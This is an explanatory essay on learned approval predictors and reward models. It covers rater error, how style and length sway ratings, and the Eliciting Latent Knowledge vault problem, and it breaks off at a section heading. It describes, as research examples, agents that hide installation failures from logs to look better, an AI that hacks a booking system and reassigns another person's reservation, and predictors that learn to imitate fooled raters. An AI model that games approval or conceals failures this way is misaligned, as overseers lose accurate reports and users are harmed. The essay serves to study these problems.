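# What a learned approval predictor outputs on actions its human raters could not judge

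## What an approval predictor is and whose approval it might predict

An approval predictor is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an action and estimates how much a person would approve of it. Developers train it on ratings that people (the raters) gave to earlier actions. An AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions) can then act on the estimates and consult a person only occasionally. The most common kind is the reward model, which AI companies use when they turn a raw language model into a chat assistant. The actions it scores are replies to users.

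This works most simply when raters can tell good actions from bad ones. Some actions are unjudgeable, meaning that raters cannot tell how good they are from what they see. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. A person can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. But someone who refuses everything they do not understand permanently gives up a large range of useful actions. An approval predictor will output a number for the accelerator design too. That number could match the judgment of someone who understood the physics, or of someone who was merely impressed by the argument.

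### The approval-directed agent

Christiano proposed running a whole agent on estimated approval in *Approval directed agents*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment extensively. He imagines a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls Hugh the overseer, the early literature's word for the rater. He contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever it calculates will bring about a specified outcome and may work against its users if they specify that outcome wrongly. He argued that approval-directed agents fail more gracefully, though this depends a good deal on how hard the agent searches for high ratings.

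Hugh does almost no rating in this scheme. Because the process is hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and take far longer over each choice than a real reviewer could, with the help of powerful computers, assistants and hindsight.

Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh would use the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 for stopping at a bridge that would have held, and still gives 0 for driving into a collapse, stopping has an expected rating slightly above 0.995, and Arthur stops. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings well in both cases. Christiano advises that ratings should reflect the stakes, and that Hugh should mark down a risky choice even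 when it turns out well.

Christiano also concedes that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. A chess program run this way plays the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be good. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended it, and it changed the course of the game. A program that chose moves by an expert's immediate approval would presumably have played something else. Hugh's hypothetical extra time is meant to raise this limit. With months to study the position, he might see the point of the move.

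The lesser ability limits how good Arthur's choices can be, but that limit doesn't guarantee safety. Arthur chooses actions only by their expected rating, so he can still choose an unsound action that Hugh overrates. Christiano grants that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he does not understand them.

### Training a stand-in for the person

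Arthur needs a way to estimate Hugh's ratings without asking him, because nobody could hire enough people to review every plan an AI would consider. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, roughly estimates that a single person going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that a useful quantity of AI labor would probably involve billions or trillions of plan evaluations.

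Even on much smaller tasks, direct human feedback can be impractical. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called it "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They trained a neural network to stand in for the person on Atari games and simulated robots, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Leike and colleagues named the general approach reward modeling. The reward model learns the user's goals from the user, and the agent learns to achieve them through reinforcement learning, using trial and error to improve the scores the model gives it.

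Raters in these projects mostly compare things, because people often find that easier than giving scores. In the 2017 experiments, a contractor watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The contractor could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the training data. This removed pairs that a rater felt unable to judge, but not pairs that a rater judged confidently and wrongly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors labeled the data, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

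The usual way to fit a reward model has changed little since. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, describes the default recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, then converts the scores of two actions *a* and *b* into the probability that a rater prefers *a*:

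P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^r(*a*) / (e^r(*a*) + e^r(*b*))

This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Elo chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the model to minimize a quantity called the loss. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen action scored 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scored 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the adjustment raises its score relative to the rejected one's.

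Sometimes raters judge each action separately instead of comparing pairs. Lambert gives a loss for answers individually labeled correct or incorrect, and it applies directly to approvals. The model outputs a probability *p* of approval, and the loss is −log *p* if the rater approved and −log(1 − *p*) if not. If the model cannot distinguish between the actions in a group and raters approved 90% of them, the average loss on that group is lowest at *p* = 0.9.

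Both losses use the rating as their only target, and neither has a term for whether the action was good. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to broader "human values".

Human feedback is now one of several stages of training. Lambert discusses it alongside rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and describes prompting language models to act as judges in place of a trained reward model. Researchers are also still exploring approval of single actions. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner discussed MONA, a method that rewards each step partly for its immediate result and partly for how sensible humans judge it to be in the long term.

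### Three kinds of approval

Christiano's essay contains more than one wording of Arthur's rule, and the wordings pick out different ratings.

- **Naive approval** is the rating the actual rater would give with the information and understanding they have. If Arthur learns only from the ratings Hugh enters, this is what the examples record.
- **Considered approval** is the rating the same person would give after thinking for a long time. This is the "at length" of the original rule.
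- **Informed approval** is the rating the same person would give if they knew and understood everything relevant about the action. Christiano comes close to it when he imagines a machine that answers questions in plain English. The question he would put to it begins by supposing that Hugh "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to decide.

All three can differ on a single action. Suppose a reviewer gets a software patch that speeds up a customer database by keeping recent records in a temporary store. The write-up is clear and the speed tests look good, so after five minutes the reviewer rates it 0.9 out of 1. Given a week with the same documents, the reviewer would notice that the write-up omits who else can read the temporary store, and would lower the rating to 0.5. An outside contractor's program reads that store, which the reviewer could not have learned from the documents,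 so the patch exposes customer records. A reviewer who knew this would rate it 0.

Thinking longer does not necessarily improve a rating. Christiano worries that very long reflection could change a person's priorities or lead them to strange conclusions, and he prefers something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

Informed approval seems impossible to achieve, but a weaker standard may be enough in practice. In a companion essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that to guide an AI's action well enough, a rater must know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more". His example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The rater only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think. Even this is hard for a rater when the AI has learned a great deal of physics.

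Anyone who wants a wiser overseer can describe one to a machine that understands English, but if the machine learns only from examples, someone has to produce the wiser ratings. Arbital's companion essay makes the same point about supervised learning (learning from labeled cases), where people must actually carry out the reflection, perhaps over a week with the help of existing AI systems. Christiano calls it a big open question whether that would leave them well enough informed. In the Arbital essay on Hugh and Arthur, he says he feels "less comfortable" with learning from examples and would not want to use it where the stakes are high. He asks whether examples can define approval at all, or whether the machine must already share a vocabulary with its programmers. He was "cautiously optimistic" that examples can define it. Today's reward models are closest to the version he was uneasy about,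 although they start from language models that have already learned a good deal of human vocabulary.

### Two kinds of error

A predictor's output can differ from informed approval because of prediction error, rater error, or both. Prediction error is the gap between the predictor's output and the rating the rater would actually give. Rater error is the gap between that rating and informed approval. If a predictor outputs 0.85 for the database patch, its prediction error is 0.05 and the rater error is 0.9.

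Researchers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts ratings held out of training, which measures only prediction error. Bringing in new raters does not necessarily reveal mistakes in the ratings themselves. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as those who had. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. But the new labelers read the same kind of text with much the same knowledge, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake that both groups made.

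Researchers have long allowed for mistakes by raters. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however large the difference between the two clips being compared. This treats rater error as noise spread evenly over all comparisons. It does not correct for a write-up that misleads nearly everyone who reads it, because that produces errors in one direction on one kind of action.

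### How Demski and Byrnes state the problem

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, places approval-directed agents at the end of a series of designs. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent predicts its reward, so it has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. One fix is to judge each plan by the agent's current utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes), under which a plan to rewrite the function generally scores badly. But the function must still represent how much the human likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate that. Approval-direction makes the human's judgment part of how the agent chooses actions. A plan to brainwash the human then looks bad, because the human who evaluates it has not yet been brainwashed. Demski saw two new difficulties with this design, which were how to trust the learned model of human evaluation and how such an agent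 could compete with agents that plan ahead.

Byrnes discusses two difficulties. A learned substitute has to replace the human inside the loop, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute "comes apart from the ground truth". The substitute also has the same gaps in knowledge as the person it replaces. An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider a plan built on "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, and the current supervisor would have no idea what it meant.

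Byrnes treats the supervisor's ignorance as a capability problem, because it limits what the agent can get done, but it also makes the trust problem worse. When the supervisor understands a plan, the obvious ground truth for the substitute to match is the supervisor's rating. For the nanotechnology plan there are at least two candidates, what the baffled supervisor would say and what the same supervisor would say after learning the field. A substitute that closely matches one may differ greatly from the other.

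### An example to calculate with

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 software patches, 80% of them simple and 20% intricate. Half of each kind are sound, meaning they do their job and break nothing else. Raters approve a simple patch exactly when it is sound. They cannot judge the intricate patches, but the write-ups are polished, so they approve 90% of both the sound and the unsound ones.

| Kind of patch | Sound | Unsound | Sound and approved | Unsound and approved |
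| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Intricate | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Informed raters would approve only the 50,000 sound patches. The actual raters approve 58,000 patches, including 9,000 unsound ones, and reject 1,000 sound ones. Naive and informed approval therefore differ on 10,000 patches, all of them intricate.

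## What a rating records when the rater cannot judge the action

In the patch example, raters approve 90% of the intricate patches because the write-ups are polished. Raters who cannot judge an action may also guess or decline to rate it. Each reaction gives the predictor different data to fit.

| What raters do with intricate patches | Approvals of the 10,000 sound ones | Approvals of the 10,000 unsound ones | Output that fits the ratings best |
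| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | No ratings | No ratings | Any output fits |
| Guess | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 for both |
| Trust the write-up | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 for both |

Raters who guess or trust the write-up approve sound and unsound intricate patches at the same rate. The predictor's loss is therefore lowest when it gives both the same score, even if it could tell them apart.

### Abstentions and guesses

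Abstentions put nothing false into the data. The predictor's output on intricate patches then depends entirely on how it extrapolates from the simple ones. (Raters who reject whatever they cannot follow are not abstaining, since their refusals enter the data as disapproval.)

How often people abstain depends on what the rating form allows. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply sixty years of behavioral research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on human ratings. They note that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option, so many people must answer without having an opinion when that option is missing. Some rating schemes offer the option but combine it with another answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators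 could choose a label that meant either that both answers were bad or that they could not judge. A developer who sees only that label can't tell a judgment from an abstention.

Even a clearly worded option would miss a reviewer who finds a misleading write-up convincing.

Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "non-attitude" for an answer with no opinion behind it. The classic evidence for non-attitudes is a 1964 study by Philip Converse, which found that people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated on several political issues. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A single rating doesn't show which of the two it is, so they suggest repeating questions and varying the wording. Repeating a question can expose guessing, because someone who guesses will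 often give a different answer the second time. But a reviewer who approves every polished write-up will be consistent, and developers would discover the problem only by showing the same patch with a plainer write-up.

### Why more ratings remove only some errors

Suppose raters understand the simple patches but give the wrong rating 20% of the time through inattention, equally often in both directions. If five people rate a patch independently and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong about 6% of the time. With 25 people, it is wrong about 0.04% of the time. A predictor benefits similarly from fitting many similar patches. It learns to output about 0.8 for sound patches and 0.2 for unsound ones, so it ranks sound patches above unsound ones.

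Each rater has a 90% chance of approving an unsound intricate patch. A majority of five then approves it 99% of the time, so asking more people makes the wrong verdict more likely. If the raters guess instead, their average rating approaches 0.5, which favors neither kind of patch but doesn't show which ones are sound.

The average of *n* independent ratings generally differs from informed approval because of chance variation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and the average rater error on that action, which stays the same however many people rate it.

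Developers can sometimes turn a systematic error into a random one. The 106 raters in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) tended to favor whichever answer came second. If developers shuffle the order, this bias helps good and bad answers equally and averages out. Shuffling doesn't remove biases about length or tone, because these are part of the answer.

Raters can also make systematic errors by avoiding effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong let more errors through than those who didn't. Paying the top performers more made no meaningful difference.

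In two public datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters also tended to err in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Guessing may explain some of that shift, since random answers on such a scale pull averages toward the middle.

### How much surface cues sway raters

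Some of the best evidence on how length affects ratings comes from practicing lawyers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality. They recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, who compared documents in pairs and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept the excellent document from each original pair and had the AI write a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

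Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length. They assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, so they attribute half of the drop, 13.3 percentage points, to length and the remaining 7 points of the original lead to other differences. The length effect may not all be rater error, because a longer legal document may contain more useful material. But the raters were experienced professionals working in their own field, and their median comparison in the main study took less than two minutes.

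Other studies find weaker effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its human preference data as consistent but modest, and finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have limited influence.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent studied formatting and language as well as length in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). They used about 137,000 votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Holding the other measured features fixed, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The same lead in length went with 8.3% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 16.8%. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, these leads raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, 52% and 54%, respectively.

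The votes don't show whether style caused the wins. Adjusting the ranking of models for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. Some stylistic features may be signs of quality.

People also like answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, and trusted the sycophantic AI more. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an AI with an objective persona lower for respect than an ordinary AI and two sycophantic ones.

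Flattery stops raising ratings when it becomes obvious, though. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested answers about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Quality ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the answers became sycophantic.

A confident tone probably raises ratings too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is about reliance rather than ratings, but people who rely too much on overconfident answers may well be treating confidence as evidence of correctness.

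Most of these effects are much smaller than the one in the patch example, which assumes for illustration that raters approve 90% of unsound intricate patches. But the measured effects are averages over many kinds of answers, including some that raters could judge on substance. Surface cues probably matter more when raters have little else to go on, though we can't tell from these averages how much more. Reward models pick up some of the same cues.

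### Rating what seems to have happened

Raters who don't care about style can still give wrong ratings if they don't see everything an agent did. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk by Dragan (2024), gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

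Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this kind of mistake mathematically. An agent's actions lead to a sequence of events *s*, whose true value to the rater is G(*s*). The rater sees only an observation O(*s*), such as a log file. From this the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence *s′* that might have happened. The rater then judges the observation by its expected value under that belief:

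G_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | O(*s*)) × G(*s′*), summed over all sequences *s′*

Here G corresponds to informed approval and G_obs to naive approval. When raters compare two sequences, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs as the score. With unlimited comparisons, standard training therefore recovers G_obs up to an added constant. The prediction error is then essentially zero, but all of the rater error remains.

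This account generously assumes that raters know what they value and weigh the possibilities correctly, apart from some randomness in their choices. A rater who also knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions could correctly estimate its average performance without seeing anything, but Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

The paper defines two ways an agent can go wrong when it maximizes G_obs, both by comparing it with an agent that does what is truly best.

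- **Deceptive inflation** means that the rater overestimates the agent's results by more on average, and that the agent looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification** means that the rater underestimates the agent's results by less on average, but that the results are truly worse. The agent has paid too much to make a good impression.

For overjustification, they give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the whole hour on last week's work leaves the advisor better informed but makes poor use of the meeting.

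Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the best-looking behavior looks better than the truly best behavior but is actually worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

### A hidden installation error

In one of their examples, an agent has installed drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip. It can now stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on the chip), or try to install CUDA with error messages turned off.

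Stopping is worth 1 to the rater and a successful installation is worth 11. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the rater dislikes the concealment. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, with no mention of CUDA.

Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, and a rater who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The rater values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Installing with errors hidden therefore has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.

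The table compares this case with one where the installation has a 10% chance of success and the rater is 90% sure that such a log hides a failure.

| What the agent does | True value, 50% case | Apparent value, 50% case | True value, 10% case | Apparent value, 10% case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

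In the 50% case, the agent should install normally, but hiding errors looks better to the rater, which is deceptive inflation. Installing normally would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a failure was missing from the log.

More suspicion doesn't solve the problem in the 10% case. The agent should stop, but the suspicious rater thinks so badly of a log with no mention of CUDA that a visible attempt looks better, even though it will probably fail. Making the attempt because it looks better is called overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated raters with these beliefs, the resulting agents hid errors in the 50% case and made the visible attempt in the 10% case.

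### What the ratings leave open when the rater's beliefs are known

If developers knew what raters believed, they could try to work backward from the ratings to what the raters value. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary training had failed, and gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The agent then behaved optimally in three of the four. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings did not contain enough information. In the fourth setting, the 50% case above, the agent still hid errors.

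A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose the rater thinks error messages were off in 20% of successful installations. The ratings then determine only the average value of a success, which is 11. Both kinds of success could be worth 11, or a success with error messages off could be worth 51 and a normal one 1, since 0.2 × 51 + 0.8 × 1 = 11. No number of ratings can distinguish these possibilities, and an agent that learned the second would turn off error messages.

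More generally, changing the values doesn't affect the ratings if the change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation the rater might make. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity and write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. Here ker **B** contains the changes that average to zero, and intersecting it with im **Γ** keeps only those that could come from assigning a reward to each state the agent passes through.

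Sometimes this limit removes the ambiguity completely. In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. A successful NumPy installation can leave the same log as stopping early, but other logs contain enough information to work out the value of each. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small enough mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the rater's values.

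### How accurate a model of the rater must be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies accuracy in a related problem, using people's actions to infer what they want. It reports one discouraging result and one more hopeful one.

The discouraging result covers settings where actions vary continuously, such as steering angles. For any dataset, the researchers can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose reward the model infers with more than half of the largest possible squared error. This construction changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data, so the researchers think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

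The hopeful result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × D

D measures how much the person's real behavior differs from the model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never cause them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their experiments, which used small grid worlds and a moon-landing game and included data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

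This is good evidence that a nearly correct model is useful, but a model that treats mistakes as occasional slips is far from correct on the intricate patches. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, so their result does not cover the kind of ambiguity in the CUDA example.

### Crediting the rating to what the rater believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, because they find it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of events. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. Evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could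 count that feedback in favor of grasping rather than hovering.

This model also covers people who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

In the model, each feature's value to the rater is multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, and the rating is the sum of these products. Suppose a reviewer rates a patch 0.9 when they believe it is fast and safe, and 0.1 when they believe it is fast but leaks data, so believing in the leak lowers the rating by 0.8. If the reviewer gave 0.9 to a patch that seemed safe but actually leaks, the corrected rating is 0.1.

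The reviewer doesn't have to be right about which patches leak. But they must sometimes believe that a patch leaks, or the ratings will never reveal how much they mind. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, across all observations, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. (The precise condition is that the possible combinations are weighted sums of the believed ones.)

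To correct the rating, a developer must know both that the reviewer thought the patch was safe and that it leaks. Lang and Forré assume that everything about how the person gives feedback is known except how much they value each feature. They recognize that nobody has a full list of the features people use, so they show that a substitute model can be enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. For example, a linear formula that agrees with the person's beliefs may translate the substitute's features into the person's features.

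The theoretical paper makes a preliminary proposal to build the substitute from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. This would work only if the model represents both what the rater believed and what actually happened, and developers can extract the two separately.

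## Why two different predictors can fit the same ratings

Suppose developers collect ratings only for the simple patches, which raters approve exactly when they are sound. A naive predictor outputs naive approval for every patch, and an informed predictor outputs informed approval. The two agree on simple patches, where both might give 0.95 to a sound patch and 0.05 to an unsound one. Both would then have a loss of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, on every rating. They differ only on intricate patches, which the training data don't include, so their losses would be equal after 80,000 ratings as well as after 800.

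### The vault and its cameras

The best-known version of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. The AI uses a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People can't follow most of the action sequences, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good. Developers train another model to predict those judgments, and the AI carries out the actions with the best predicted judgment.

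The model that predicts the judgments is an approval predictor. It will give a high score to any plan that ends with what looks like a diamond on camera, even if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake. In the version of the story in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens.

More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues propose asking the AI what happened instead. If the AI correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its internal calculations presumably represent the tampering somewhere. Developers could add a "reporter" that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on cases that people understand, for example by letting a weak AI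 run the vault so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers correctly when nobody can follow the plan.

Two very different reporters could come out of this training.

- **The direct translator** puts the model's internal state into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports, say, that it is in a robber's bag.
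- **The human simulator** uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases people believe what is true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ when a sophisticated plan leaves a convincing picture of a diamond that is gone. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its loss.)

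Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is similar to the patches. A human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. A model that fits these labels perfectly may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They show that if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, and the training method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training, the method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

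Real training methods probably have an inductive bias, meaning that they are more likely to produce some functions than others that fit the data equally well, perhaps because those functions are simpler. The theorem therefore shows that the labels alone cannot guarantee which function is learned, but it does not make the imitator more likely.

### From answering questions to predicting approval

The naive predictor corresponds to the human simulator and the informed predictor to the direct translator, but the analogy is loose because the reporter and the approval predictor have different tasks. The reporter is asked about the diamond, so it fails if it repeats a fooled person's belief. Developers train the approval predictor to predict reviewers' ratings, so copying a fooled reviewer gives it zero prediction error. By that standard, the informed predictor is the faulty one, since it outputs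 0.05 for patches that raters approve 90% of the time.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the ARC report, argues that a model trained on perfect answers would more naturally learn to figure out the answer than to predict what people think, since predicting people adds a step. This reason for optimism doesn't apply to an approval predictor, because predicting what people think is already its task.

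The vault story also assumes that the model already has the relevant knowledge, because the model could not predict the footage without it. A reward model can predict ratings of polished patches without determining whether they are sound. If it starts from a language model with extensive knowledge of code, it may be able to tell which patches are sound. Without that knowledge, training can't turn it into an informed predictor, and developers can at best hope for uncertain predictions.

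Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to plain facts, like whether the diamond is in the room, but informed approval depends on values too. A reviewer who knows that a patch doubles a database's speed and slightly raises the risk of a leak still has to decide which matters more. Ratings of simple patches are useful evidence of how reviewers weigh the two.

### How mistaken ratings break the tie

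Now suppose developers add ratings of intricate patches to the training data. Raters approve 90% of these patches, whether or not they are sound. The informed predictor still gives 0.95 to sound patches and 0.05 to unsound ones, while the naive predictor gives 0.9 to every intricate patch. The table shows the loss for each kind of rating in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Patch and rating | Share of intricate ratings | Loss of informed predictor | Loss of naive predictor |
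| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, approved | 45% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Sound, rejected | 5% | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Unsound, approved | 45% | 3.00 | 0.11 |
| Unsound, rejected | 5% | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 1.52 | 0.33 |

On rated intricate patches, the naive predictor's loss is therefore lower by an average of about 1.2 nats (1.73 bits) per patch. Nearly all of this gap comes from unsound patches that raters approved. A more cautious informed predictor would narrow the gap. If it gave 0.6 to sound intricate patches and 0.4 to unsound ones, its average loss would be 0.71, still more than twice the naive predictor's.

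We can treat the two predictors as rival hypotheses about the ratings. By Bayes' rule, each rating multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. One approval of an unsound intricate patch shifts the odds toward the naive predictor by a factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18. After 100 ratings of intricate patches, the expected shift is about 173 bits, or a factor of 2^173. For the two predictors to end up equally probable, the learning method's inductive bias would have to favor the informed predictor by the same factor before any ratings.

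That is a factor of about 10^52, but 173 bits is only the information in about 22 characters of text, at eight bits per character. With a learning method that favors functions with short descriptions, the informed predictor would make up for this factor if its description were about 173 bits shorter than the naive one's.

In general, the informed predictor stays ahead only if

*H* > *n* × *d*

where *H* is its head start, *n* is the number of rated actions on which the two predictors differ, and *d* is the average extra loss of the informed predictor on those actions. If raters approve an action with probability *a*, the naive predictor outputs *a*, and the informed predictor outputs *p*, then the expected extra loss on that action is

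*a* ln(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *a* and positive otherwise. A head start of 1,000 bits would cover about 578 intricate patches. If the training data included all 20,000 intricate patches from the example, the informed predictor would need almost 35,000 bits.

Neural networks change gradually during training, often over several passes through the same data, rather than comparing two finished hypotheses. The rule therefore gives only which hypothesis training favors and roughly how strongly.

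Rater mistakes that a model can predict favor the predictor that imitates the raters. Random slips on simple patches lower both predictors' accuracy equally, because neither can predict which ratings will be wrong. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction between noisy and learnable mistakes. They prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions imitates the evaluator. This is almost true by definition, since performing optimally here means matching the evaluator's best guess. Christiano made the point informally in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, worrying that predictable errors would reward a model for gaming the loss function.

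According to Astral Codex Ten, a single wrong label is enough to rule out "tell the truth" and leave "say what the questioner thinks is true" as the rule that fits all the labels. This holds when a rule must match every label exactly. A predictor that outputs probabilities can remain favored despite a few mistakes if it starts with a large enough advantage.

### Yudkowsky's argument that the best fit includes the rater

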